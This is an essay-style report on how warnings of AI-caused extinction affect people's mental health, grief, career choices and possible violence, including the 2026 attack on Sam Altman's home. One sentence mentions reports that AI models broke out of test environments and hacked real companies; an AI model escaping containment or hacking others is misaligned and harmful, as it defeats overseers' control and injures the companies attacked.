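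Bendell said that inevitability was only his own view, and that his movement welcomed people who thought collapse was merely likely. The revised edition is less clear on this, because it still says that deep adaptation takes "the inevitability of societal collapse" as its starting point. His supporters' main Facebook group also discouraged posts about cutting emissions. The rule was sensible enough for a support group, and Bendell compared it to climate campaigners not wanting every post to be about adaptation. But it meant that people who grieved together there were more likely to prepare for collapse than to try to prevent it. In 2024 he wrote that later measurements of warming and sea-level rise had borne him out. Faster warming makes his fears more plausible but doesn't make collapse certain.

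### Grieving on purpose

The closest counterpart to Macy among people who worry about AI is Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website. He meant his 2022 post *Deliberate Grieving* to open a series about grieving for a world that might or might not be doomed. He argues that people who cling to something they have lost make bad plans, because they still plan for a world that contains it. He adds that their colleagues then have to work around the clinging.

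His method has five steps. At first he is just annoyed, frightened or defensive. Then he notices he is clinging to something, and tells himself it is time to grieve. In the fourth step, which can take months, he works out exactly what he wanted and whether he can still have it. If he can't, there is often a moment when this sinks in, and he cries or lets go. He practices on small losses, such as a design for the website that his colleagues didn't want. A friend of his held a funeral for her good relationship with a doctor who had become impatient and sharp. She lit a candle, remembered how the doctor had helped her, blew it out and got on with her day.

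Arnold prefers "grieving" to "letting go" because a person who grieves something admits it was worth having. He quotes another writer, Logan Strohl, who thinks people easily confuse letting go with giving up but don't give up by accident when they mean to grieve. One reader thought much of grieving was a performance and that someone willing to be ruthless could make the same hard choices without it.

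For larger losses, Arnold turned to ritual. At the end of 2021, he and a few friends sat by a fire for about an hour, mostly in silence. Public solstice gatherings usually end with a return to the light, but his group deliberately left that out. He had been struggling with his feelings about his community and about existential risk, including whether he was obliged to work harder to prevent it. After the ceremony, he estimated that a third of his "heavy melancholy" had lifted. A second ceremony a year later removed most of the rest, and he felt no need for another the following winter.

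This is a more careful record than most people keep of their moods, but it covers one man over two years, and he might have recovered anyway. It also doesn't measure what he did. The essay seems to have helped others, since four or five people thanked him for it privately, but he warned readers that he had somewhat oversold his approach and that major grief still takes a long time.

The larger solstice gatherings have also addressed the subject. At one in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis's essay on living with the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things" when the bomb came, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts. He had little patience for gloom, because everyone was going to die anyway. That reasoning may comfort someone who fears her own death, but it offers less to someone who fears human extinction.

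### Must mood match the forecast?

Nate Soares thinks people should stop adjusting their mood to the state of the world, or as he puts it, "detach the grim-o-meter." He compares people who make this adjustment to a film detective who grows grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger increases. A detective can keep that up for a week, but a person has perhaps a dozen levels of grimness, and the world has billions of lives and millions of deaths a year. Anyone who tried to be as grim as the world warrants would stay at the highest level until humanity was safe. Soares would save grimness for hard work and relax when the work allows. He sees nothing wrong with looking directly at the world's horrors, feeling a cold resolve and then going on a picnic.

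*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) sets advice of this kind beside a seemingly opposite view from Yudkowsky, who wrote in "Feeling Rational" that when something terrible happens he doesn't run from his sadness or look for false consolations, because "it is rational to feel." The two positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky is defending sadness as a response to terrible events, while Soares is talking about a person's everyday mood. A researcher could weep by the fire in December and still enjoy her lunch in March without being wrong about AI either time.

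Soares tells people to look at the dark facts, so it wouldn't be quite fair to accuse him of recommending numbness, as Macy might have. But a reader could easily take only the picnic from his advice and avoid the facts. Scammell and DivineMango pass on a related warning that ignoring "useless" emotions is not the same as dealing with them. They don't recommend either approach to everyone, and suggest that readers try several to see which helps.

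### Losses that have not happened

People in Rigolet have already seen the sea ice change, but grief over human extinction can only be anticipatory, because nobody would be left to mourn afterwards. Cunsolo and Ellis's definition allows for this kind of grief, but Arnold's method fits it badly. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and reaches Arnold's fourth step ought to find that humanity is still here and will probably survive. Arnold allows for that result, since he sometimes discovers that what he is clinging to is real and worth preserving. More than a year after the essay appeared, he still hoped to write a sequel on "pre-grieving" when the loss is uncertain.

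She may have other losses to grieve, though. In February 2024 Arnold published a list, *Things I've Grieved*. One entry is the idea that he could live in a small, cute village and ignore the existential risk that threatens it. Another is the hope that he could be content without trying to be a hero, but humanity isn't on the list. He gave up a carefree life because of a risk, and that life is gone even if the danger passes. People can mourn such losses without claiming that doom is nearly certain.

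Climate damage also comes in degrees. Okjökull is gone, but Iceland has other glaciers, and Nicholas and colleagues could argue that there is always further harm to prevent. Even people who have given up on preventing collapse can store food, make nuclear plants safer or get to know their neighbors. Someone who has given up on preventing extinction can try to delay it and be kind to people in the meantime, but she has no aftermath to prepare for. The last stage of a grief group modeled on Macy's workshops will help her much more if someone in the group knows of something that might lower the risk.

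## What does talk of near-certain extinction do to anxious and young people?

Therapists now describe clients who bring up AI in ordinary sessions, whereas Joanna Macy's workshops drew adults who had already decided to talk about their dread. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects two accounts that appeared in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Candice Thompson, who practices in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, even with clients who don't work in technology. She said that in her "clinical lifetime" she had "never seen an existential threat like this." Mark Wilkes wrote in *Deseret News* about "techistential dread," the vertigo of wondering whether the next advance will help people or hurt them.

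As a therapist, Thompson can compare this year's clients with earlier ones, so her remark is better evidence than one client's impression. But she sees only people who have sought help, in the region where much of the industry is based. "Existential" is also ambiguous, because therapists use it for worries about meaning as well as survival. Her clients may fear that everyone will die or that nobody will need them. The dread Wilkes describes comes from not knowing how things will turn out, which is different from being sure that they will end badly.

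### Fear of extinction and fear for a job

Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* describes two young people who spoke to *Forbes* in 2025. Both doubted the value of a degree, one because AI might kill her and the other because it might automate careers. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried that she "might not be alive to graduate." She thought most scenarios ended in human extinction. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, sympathized with students who leave. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year subtracted from a short career.

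Blair's choice makes sense given her forecast, just as Nate Soares's empty retirement account makes sense given his. She also didn't give up, and went to work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. If she is wrong about the danger, she may have sacrificed a lot needlessly, but one interview can't show whether she was in distress or simply persuaded.

Fear of extinction can also put students off AI. Some high school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they didn't want to be part of that. An investor in the company, who thinks such fears are overblown, reported this without giving the number of students.

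When young people talk to pollsters about AI, they mostly talk about work, school and thinking for themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 39% in 2024, and that 73% of the under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Americans over 65 were slightly more concerned (59%) but less likely to expect job losses (63%), so concern about AI isn't limited to the young, and expected job losses don't fully explain it.

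*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that let teenagers explain their views in their own words. Only 26% thought AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 15% thought it would be bad for them personally. Of those who expected harm to society, a quarter mentioned jobs (6% or 7% of all teenagers) and about a tenth called AI a threat or ripe for misuse (under 3% of all teenagers). One girl wrote that the wrong person "could make AI turn against humans." An open question records whatever comes to mind first, so it would miss a boy who sometimes lies awake worrying about extinction but thinks of homework when asked.

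In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 69% of people aged 16 to 29 and 68% of university students were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. A third of the students expected AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest. Yet 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public, and 56% were excited about new job opportunities, so some students were both worried and excited.

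Thriveworks' *2026 Pulse on Mental Health Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring anxiety. When asked what caused them anxiety, 21% of American adults named the increasing use of AI, compared with 48% who named money and 18% who named contagious disease. Thriveworks sells therapy, and in a later article on coping with AI anxiety it rounded its figure up to "roughly 1 in 4." The news site WSOC TV ran that article as *Survey* (2026) with "1 in 4" in the headline, though one in five would have been closer. Jami Dumler, one of the company's clinical directors, described AI anxiety as "a wide umbrella with lots of different buckets underneath it." The article's examples include privacy, faked images, job security and existential dread, so the 21% doesn't show how many people fear extinction.

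Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that did ask about extinction, though of voters of all ages. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% held the belief without ranking AI that high, only about 2% of voters did both. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, barely above the 6% among all voters. "Don't care" may be too strong, because voters can dread something they don't think politicians can fix. But many people evidently tell pollsters that extinction is likely and still worry about everyday things like rent, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who gives that answer is distressed.

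The wording of a question also affects how worried people seem. An earlier YouGov poll found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. But it also found less concern about human extinction in general than about several particular causes of it, including AI. Anyone who fears extinction from AI must also fear extinction, so naming a cause seems to prompt some of the reported worry.

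| Survey | Who answered | Organizer or sponsor | Worry reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI in daily life; jobs |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Pew Research Center | Harm to society or to oneself |
| King's College London | 1,002 people aged 16–29 and 1,000 students in Britain, April 2026 | The university's Policy Institute | Jobs and the economy |
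| Thriveworks | 2,000 US adults, March 2026 | A therapy company | Sources of anxiety |
| Jain | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | The magazine *The Argument* | Extinction |

Students who reconsider their plans because of AI also seem to be thinking mainly about jobs. California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* mentions a Gallup study in which almost half of students working toward a bachelor's degree said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major. Students in technology and vocational fields seemed especially uneasy. Extinction would end careers in every field, so the difference between fields suggests that most of these students had jobs in mind. Parents add to the pressure. King's College London found that 29% of parents with children aged 11 to 29 had encouraged them to consider careers that AI was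 less likely to affect, and 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it.

### What readers of the "death with dignity" post reported

The most direct evidence of how claims of near-certain doom affect people is what their readers have written. The reader who cried over Yudkowsky's 2022 post asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. They had noticed that some people seemed fine and others badly harmed, and they counted themselves among the harmed. They guessed that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly," and argued that better guidance would also make those researchers more productive. They then partly withdrew the request because they suspected that good guidance would be too hard to work out to justify much spending.

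A climate activist replied that their own movement had faced the same problem when despair began to paralyze members. The movement set up trainings and task forces on mental health, which the activist said were working. In the activist's experience, people did not need optimism to have the kind of hope that keeps them active.

Other readers felt motivated, including the one who planned to spend four days thinking about alignment. Another asked what they could do besides research. To test this reader, someone asked how an AI safety conference might do more harm than good. The reader gave a long list, which included a speaker charming donors into funding the wrong project and a bus crash killing several researchers. The list encouraged the questioner, who suggested that the reader try building the movement. Distress and motivation could also occur together, since the reader who cried was also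 proposing a project.

These comments show that the post could badly upset people and could also motivate them. They also suggest questions for a survey, such as whether a reader has anyone to talk to. They can't show how common either reaction was, because readers chose whether to comment. Suppose 10,000 people read a bleak post, 500 are badly upset and 200 are inspired. If one in 100 of the upset readers comments and one in 20 of the inspired ones does, the thread will have five unhappy comments and ten enthusiastic ones. Somebody reading the thread would conclude that inspired readers outnumbered upset ones two to one, when 500 were upset and only 200 were inspired. The bias could as easily run the other way, if upset readers were more likely to comment.

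Comments also show only how readers felt when they wrote them. A reader who cried in April 2022 may have felt fine within days, or may have slept badly for a year. Therapists' accounts can follow a client for months, but they leave out people who read the same post and weren't troubled by it.

### Children and the bomb

Earlier generations also heard that they might not grow up. In *The AI Pandemic*, the psychiatrist Hsiung quotes a call for conference papers that describes global anxiety shifting over fifty years from nuclear war to climate change and now to AI. He wondered whether the call was catastrophizing. The comparison is loose, and the AI fear in the call is enslavement to machines, not extinction. But psychiatrists and psychologists studied how young people responded to both older threats, and they ran into problems that matter for AI too.

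William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to more than 1,000 American schoolchildren between 1978 and 1980 and published the results in a 1982 report of the American Psychiatric Association. They asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, and whether nuclear advances had affected the students' thoughts about marriage, children or the future. Many answers were bleak, and some students doubted that they would live long enough to have families. But the sample was not random, and students could largely tell from the questions which answers would interest the two psychiatrists.

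Robert Coles, another child psychiatrist, objected that researchers and campaigners were generalizing from a particular kind of child. In *The Moral Life of Children* (1986), he reported that the children who talked most about nuclear war tended to come from well-off, educated families, often with parents who were active on the issue, while poorer children had more immediate worries. On his account, adults had instilled some of the fear they found in children.

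National surveys partly answer this objection. In the University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future study, the share of high school seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982. That year, about a third agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes. These students can't all have had parents in the disarmament movement. Still, most seniors didn't often worry about nuclear war, and those who did weren't necessarily ill.

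A Finnish team led by Kari Poikolainen questioned teenagers around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and again five years later. In 2004 the team reported that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have developed a common mental disorder. The fear may have contributed to the disorders, or it may have been an early sign of a temperament that would have led to them anyway, and it's impossible to tell which from an observational study.

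Coles's question also applies to the accounts of AI distress, which come from a Silicon Valley therapist, an MIT student and the readers of a forum about AI risk. Polls suggest that many people believe AI could end humanity, but most of those known to be suffering over it live or work close to the subject. That might be because they hear the most alarming talk, because they understand the danger better, or because journalists know where to find them. Their distress is real in any case, and like a child who fears missiles because her parents march against them, they may also be right about the danger.

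### Climate change and "humanity is doomed"

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues carried out the largest comparable study for climate change, surveying 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries with funding from the campaign group Avaaz. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey also found that 56% agreed with the statement that humanity is doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Family plans matter just as much for AI, but the evidence there so far mostly concerns majors and careers.

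The yes-or-no question about doom gave no date or probability, so the 56% who agreed need not have expected extinction. Some may have meant that things will get much worse. The totals also show that at least a tenth of the sample agreed that humanity was doomed but did not say that their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. As with Jain's voters, people can give a bleak answer without their lives being disrupted, though a very large number of people in this study reported both.

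Agreement was highest in India and the Philippines, at nearly three-quarters. Heat waves and typhoons are familiar there, so gloomy speeches probably don't explain most of the result. Online panels leave out people without internet access, which matters more in those countries than in Finland. Hickman and colleagues found that distress was associated with a belief that governments were failing and betraying the young. Teenagers may be upset less by the size of a danger than by the impression that the adults in charge know about it and carry on. Much of Coxon's complaint about AI companies was that they were doing this.

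Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied how young people cope with worry about climate change. In a 2012 study of 293 twelve-year-olds, she distinguished children who played the problem down, children who focused on solving it, and children who found meaning in the situation, for instance by trusting that scientists and other people were also working on it. Those who played it down did less for the environment. Those who focused on solving it did more but tended to feel worse in general, while those who found meaning did more and tended to feel better.

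Ojala's results are correlations, and cheerful children may find it easier to trust people. Still, the results suggest that giving a child something to do may not be enough to protect her if she thinks the outcome depends on her. A twelve-year-old can cycle to school to help the climate, but it is hard to name anything she could do about superintelligence. She may therefore need to believe that competent adults are working on the problem, and a declaration that everybody has failed contradicts that belief.

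### Why the cause is hard to establish

A hypothetical 19-year-old is already anxious in mid-September 2026. She has slept badly since spring and hasn't found an internship. That week she reads that AI models broke out of test environments and hacked real companies, sees Coxon's thread, sees a headline that changed his "could" to "will," and watches a friend cry about it in a video. If she tells her therapist that doom talk made her anxious, she may be right. But she was anxious before that week, and the news, the coverage and the tone reached her almost together, so she can't know how she would have felt without the video.

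Many people were already anxious. In the American Psychiatric Association's *2026 Annual Mental Health Poll* (2026), 48% of respondents said they were more anxious than a year earlier, up from 43% in the 2025 poll. Gallup (2026) reported in June that 51% of Gen Z adults felt their lives lacked meaning, purpose or both. Neither figure is about AI. Young Americans' concern about AI had been rising for two years before the September warnings, so those warnings can't have started it, though earlier ones may have contributed.

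Anxious people may also seek out frightening material, or avoid the thing that frightens them. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. According to Gizmodo, 60% of those who didn't use AI were anxious about it, compared with 28% of daily users. Using AI might reassure people, or people who dread it might avoid it. Thriveworks cites another study, of more than 20,000 American adults, in which heavier AI use was associated with more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The two results don't conflict, because someone can feel relaxed about AI and still be depressed or anxious about other things, but citing only one of them could make AI seem either reassuring or harmful.

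The effect of the threat itself is harder to separate from the effect of the warnings' tone. If AI is becoming more dangerous, researchers will sound gloomier and listeners will grow more afraid, even if no listener pays attention to tone. Part of the fear would then be a sensible response to the facts. The warnings may add to that fear, but silencing them would not help listeners much if the danger is real.

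Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) says that alarming headlines and predictions of a jobs "bloodbath" are "clearly influencing the bad vibes." That is plausible, but the trend in Pew's figures can't show this, because falling hiring of young workers would produce the same trend even without the headlines.

Asking people what caused their feelings doesn't reliably show the cause. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about why they reacted as they did, and tend to offer whatever explanation sounds reasonable. Beardslee and Mack relied on students' own explanations when they asked whether nuclear advances had changed their plans, as did Gallup when it asked whether AI had made students reconsider their majors. The answers are good evidence of what young people believe about their worries, but weaker evidence of what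 would have happened without nuclear advances or AI.

### A study that would separate the causes

An experiment could present the same facts in different ways. Researchers might recruit 4,000 adults aged 18 to 25, measure their anxiety, sleep and news habits, and a month later randomly assign each person to one of five short talks by the same actor.

| Group | Forecast of extinction from AI | Delivery |
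|---|---|---|
| A | 10% risk | Calm |
| B | 10% risk | Grieving |
| C | Almost certain | Calm |
| D | Almost certain | Grieving |
| E | None (a talk on the history of computing) | Calm |

Random assignment would spread existing anxiety evenly across the groups, and everyone would be living through the same news. If each letter stands for a group's average anxiety afterward, then

effect of grief = ½ [(*B* − *A*) + (*D* − *C*)],

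effect of near-certainty = ½ [(*C* − *A*) + (*D* − *B*)].

Comparing *A* with *E* would show the effect of a calm warning of a 10% risk by itself. With 800 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of grief as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. They would need a much larger sample to learn whether grief does more harm when the forecast is also near-certain. They would also need one to learn whether people who were already anxious suffer most, which is probably what a worried parent would most like to know.

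Researchers should measure anxiety again a day, a week and three months after people hear a warning, because distress that lasts one evening doesn't amount to an illness. They should ask separately about fears of extinction and fears about jobs. They should also ask whether people have changed their plans, since a student might have dropped out even if the anxiety has passed.

The experiment would expose Groups C and D to a forecast far gloomier than most specialists' own. To do this ethically, the researchers would have to exclude people in crisis, tell participants afterward what other experts think, and offer support. They should probably also exclude children, which means they would learn little about twelve-year-olds. One talk by an actor is also a much weaker influence than two years of posts from people a student admires.

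Researchers could test everyday exposure more safely by taking some of it away. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and found a small improvement in their well-being. A similar study could pay half of a group of students to mute AI news and AI accounts for a month. If those students felt better, that would be good evidence that what they had been reading affected them. But they would have missed the grief, the forecasts and the news about jobs together, so researchers would still need the five talks to find out which of these mattered.

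## Does despair about AI lead to violence?

Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to see whether talk of doom makes people violent. The debate has instead centered on one attack in April 2026, and the man accused of it has pleaded not guilty.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that he threw the firebomb and then threatened to burn down the headquarters.

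A federal complaint alleges that a Texas man went to California to kill Sam Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Officers allegedly found him carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning," which advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. Its author discussed "our impending extinction" and wrote that anyone who urges others to kill "must lead by example."

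Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges could bring a life sentence. He denied them all on 5 May.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that at a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor said the suspect had planned the attack for weeks. His public defender said his mental health had been declining and he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge kept him in jail as a danger to the public but acknowledged that he might be seriously mentally ill. Both lawyers could be right, since a person can plan for weeks while psychotic.

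*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel and might have helped him. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that the man's lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. No trial had yet tested the evidence about what he did or why.

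### His contact with PauseAI

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI. The group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might want them.

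Garry's List, which blames the attack on doomer ideology, says he held six "community roles" within PauseAI. On Discord, a role is a label on an account, and many forums let members choose their own. If his roles were labels of this kind, they don't contradict PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the organization.

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a December 2025 forum message linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message sounds like a threat after the attack, but at the time, a moderator on the forum of a group that organizes protests could easily have read it as a call to attend one.

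He was more explicit elsewhere. Stop AI, a separate group that favors civil disobedience, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after getting a firm yes. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurance executive. That killing, which he may have seen as an example to copy, had nothing to do with AI.

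### The charge of incitement

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that doomers "need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." Wright (2026) reports in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Krishnan also called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that putting some of these ideas into the world has consequences.

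American law defines incitement narrowly. Since 1969, the Supreme Court has protected even speech that advocates crime, unless the speaker intends to produce immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that argues for a treaty falls far short of that standard. Krishnan's appeal to logic also fails, because the book argues that everyone dies if *anyone* builds superintelligence. By that argument, killing one builder would save nobody, since the others would carry on.

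Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made a more careful version of the charge. She told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalized by apocalyptic talk even if nobody calls for violence, and she said that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American sister group, never advocates it. Her claim is harder to dismiss than Krishnan's because readers can draw conclusions an author never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares want their readers to conclude that governments must act, but a reader who has given up on governments may conclude instead that violence is justified.

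Robert Wright accepts that speech can make a crime more likely without making the speaker morally responsible for it. But he sees no more reason to blame Yudkowsky's arguments than to blame the impression that rich people are keeping those arguments out of politics. His example is the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to a political group that opposes AI regulation. Wright is guessing about the motives of a man he has never met, as is everyone else in this argument.

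The AI industry has also spread alarm. Gizmodo points out that AI executives told Congress how frightening the technology was and are now telling everyone else to calm down. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If frightening forecasts lead to firebombings, his could also have contributed. Altman first suspected that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* had contributed to the attack, though in the same blog post he called fear and anxiety about AI justified.

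Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that Lehane's remarks lumped all critics together as "doomers" and treated it as inappropriate for them to voice concern. After reading the full interview, he said that Lehane had been clear about the need for honesty and had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

The crime has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, whoever influenced the attacker. If a chemist correctly reports that a factory is poisoning a town's water and a resident then shoots at the owner, the water is still poisonous. The chemist would be more to blame if she had found a 10% risk of poisoning and announced that everybody was going to die. Such an exaggeration gives an unstable listener a stronger motive for violence without giving other residents any useful information.

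### Nothing left to lose

Jem Bendell praised "the power of having nothing to lose" as a source of civil disobedience. The same attitude could also lead to violence. Someone who believes that she and everyone she loves will soon die may stop caring about prison, her reputation or the law, because these deter her only if she expects a future.

But having nothing to lose is not a reason to attack anyone. For violence to make sense as a way to prevent extinction, a person must also believe that it would lower the risk and that nothing peaceful would work as well. Someone in complete despair rejects the first belief, because they think nothing can prevent extinction, including violence.

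Campaigners have good grounds for thinking that violence would raise the risk. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that collected reactions to the attack, quotes Nate Soares's argument that killing for a cause makes leaders feel like cowards if they then support it. In the formula used earlier, an attack would lower *r*, the chance of a firm response from governments. If the risk of extinction is 90% without such a response and 10% with one, an attack that cuts the chance of a response from 20% to 15% raises the overall risk from 74% to 78%. These numbers are invented, but the more a person expects a treaty to reduce the risk, the more reason she has to fear an attack made in support of it.

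The same calculation gives no reason against violence to someone who thinks a treaty would achieve nothing. For him *a* equals *b*, so he loses nothing if an attack ruins the treaty's chances. Complete despair therefore removes the practical objection to violence, but it also removes the practical reason for it. He may still want revenge, or to be remembered for the short time he thinks remains.

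Condemning violence only because it backfires is a seriously weak position. A critic quoted in The AI Daily Brief complained that people who warn about extinction mostly condemn violence for that reason, which differs from simply not wanting it. The complaint applies to David Krueger, an AI researcher who denounced violent attacks because "they would backfire," and to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that breaking one's ethics wouldn't save the world anyway. It doesn't apply to Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective," or to the Future of Life Institute, whose *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "utterly indefensible."

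The practical argument against violence is also uncertain. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical flank whose outbursts can make the moderates look more credible. If he is right, even a person who still hopes for a treaty needs a moral reason to reject violence.

The accused man's public writings don't sound like complete despair. A January 2026 post that Garry's List attributes to him called extinction "nearly certain," but the site says he also shared charts of AI's progress with the caption "if we do nothing very soon we will die." A document titled "Your Last Warning" implies that its readers could still change course. If he wrote all this, he called extinction nearly certain but believed drastic action might prevent it. Someone warned that extinction is still preventable won't necessarily choose a peaceful way to prevent it.

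Readers should be cautious about treating the document as reasoning, though. It ends with a letter to Altman in which the writer says he would take Altman's survival "by some miracle" as a sign from the divine. That may be rhetoric, or it may reflect the psychosis the writer's lawyer described.

### Apocalyptic belief and violence

Most people who have expected the end of the world have hurt nobody. After their disappointment in 1844, many Millerites joined other churches. In 1998 the leader of Chen Tao, a Taiwanese religious group that had moved to Texas, announced that God would appear on television and then in person. When neither happened, he admitted his mistake and the group gradually broke up peacefully.

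In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger compared Chen Tao with groups that ended in bloodshed. She found that expecting a catastrophe wasn't enough to explain violence. It also mattered whether believers felt persecuted, whether their main goal was failing, and how police and other outsiders treated them. Comparing a handful of groups can suggest such conditions but can't measure how much each one contributes to violence.

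Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example of apocalyptic terrorism, is a poor guide to what people who fear extinction from AI might do. The Japanese group killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader imagined a purified world after Armageddon, which is why Robert Jay Lifton called his study of the group *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). People who fear extinction from AI expect nobody to survive it, and they want to prevent the end rather than hasten it.

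Research on protest is more useful. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues published surveys of German students angry about tuition fees and of Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought their group could achieve its goals were more inclined toward peaceful action and less inclined toward violence or other extreme acts. These are correlations, and most people who approve of violence in a survey never commit any, but the results fit Wright's suspicion about blocked political channels. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, similarly argues that the Luddites, English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. People who fear AI may be more likely to turn to violence if they lose faith in politics than if they lose hope of survival.

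One alleged attacker is very weak evidence about the millions of people who share his fear. In a POLITICO poll, 17% of Americans said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, which would amount to roughly 45 million adults. Nobody could use this belief alone to predict who will become violent. The belief could still be harmful, because it could make a person several times more likely to become violent while leaving that likelihood tiny.

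A single case also can't show a trend. If this was the only such attack in a year, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 40 years to nearly six a year. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time.

People can make the number look larger by adding cases with other motives. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and the councilman found a note reading "No data centers." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that residents who oppose such projects worry about power bills and noise, and police gave no motive for the shooting. Weiss-Blatt also cites a lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025, after callers told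 police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people there. Goldman's account of the threat gives no motive, so the threat is weak evidence about fear of extinction.

Even a full confession wouldn't settle whether hearing about AI risk led the defendant to violence. If the defense is right that he was psychotic, he might have fixed on another enemy had he never heard of AI risk, or he might have recovered without harming anyone. The content of delusions often comes from whatever people around the patient are talking about, so an AI theme doesn't show that talk about AI caused the illness.

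### Do peaceful movements restrain people?

PauseAI argues that silencing groups like itself would leave frightened people isolated, with nobody "urging restraint or offering peaceful paths for action." Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI likewise wants to give people something to do other than violence. The accused man's history complicates this argument, since he had found both groups. But nobody can count the attacks that peaceful groups may have prevented.

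Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejects blaming AI safety advocates for the attack. He also thinks people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and that preventing this takes continuous work. He is right not to treat condemning such acts afterward as enough.

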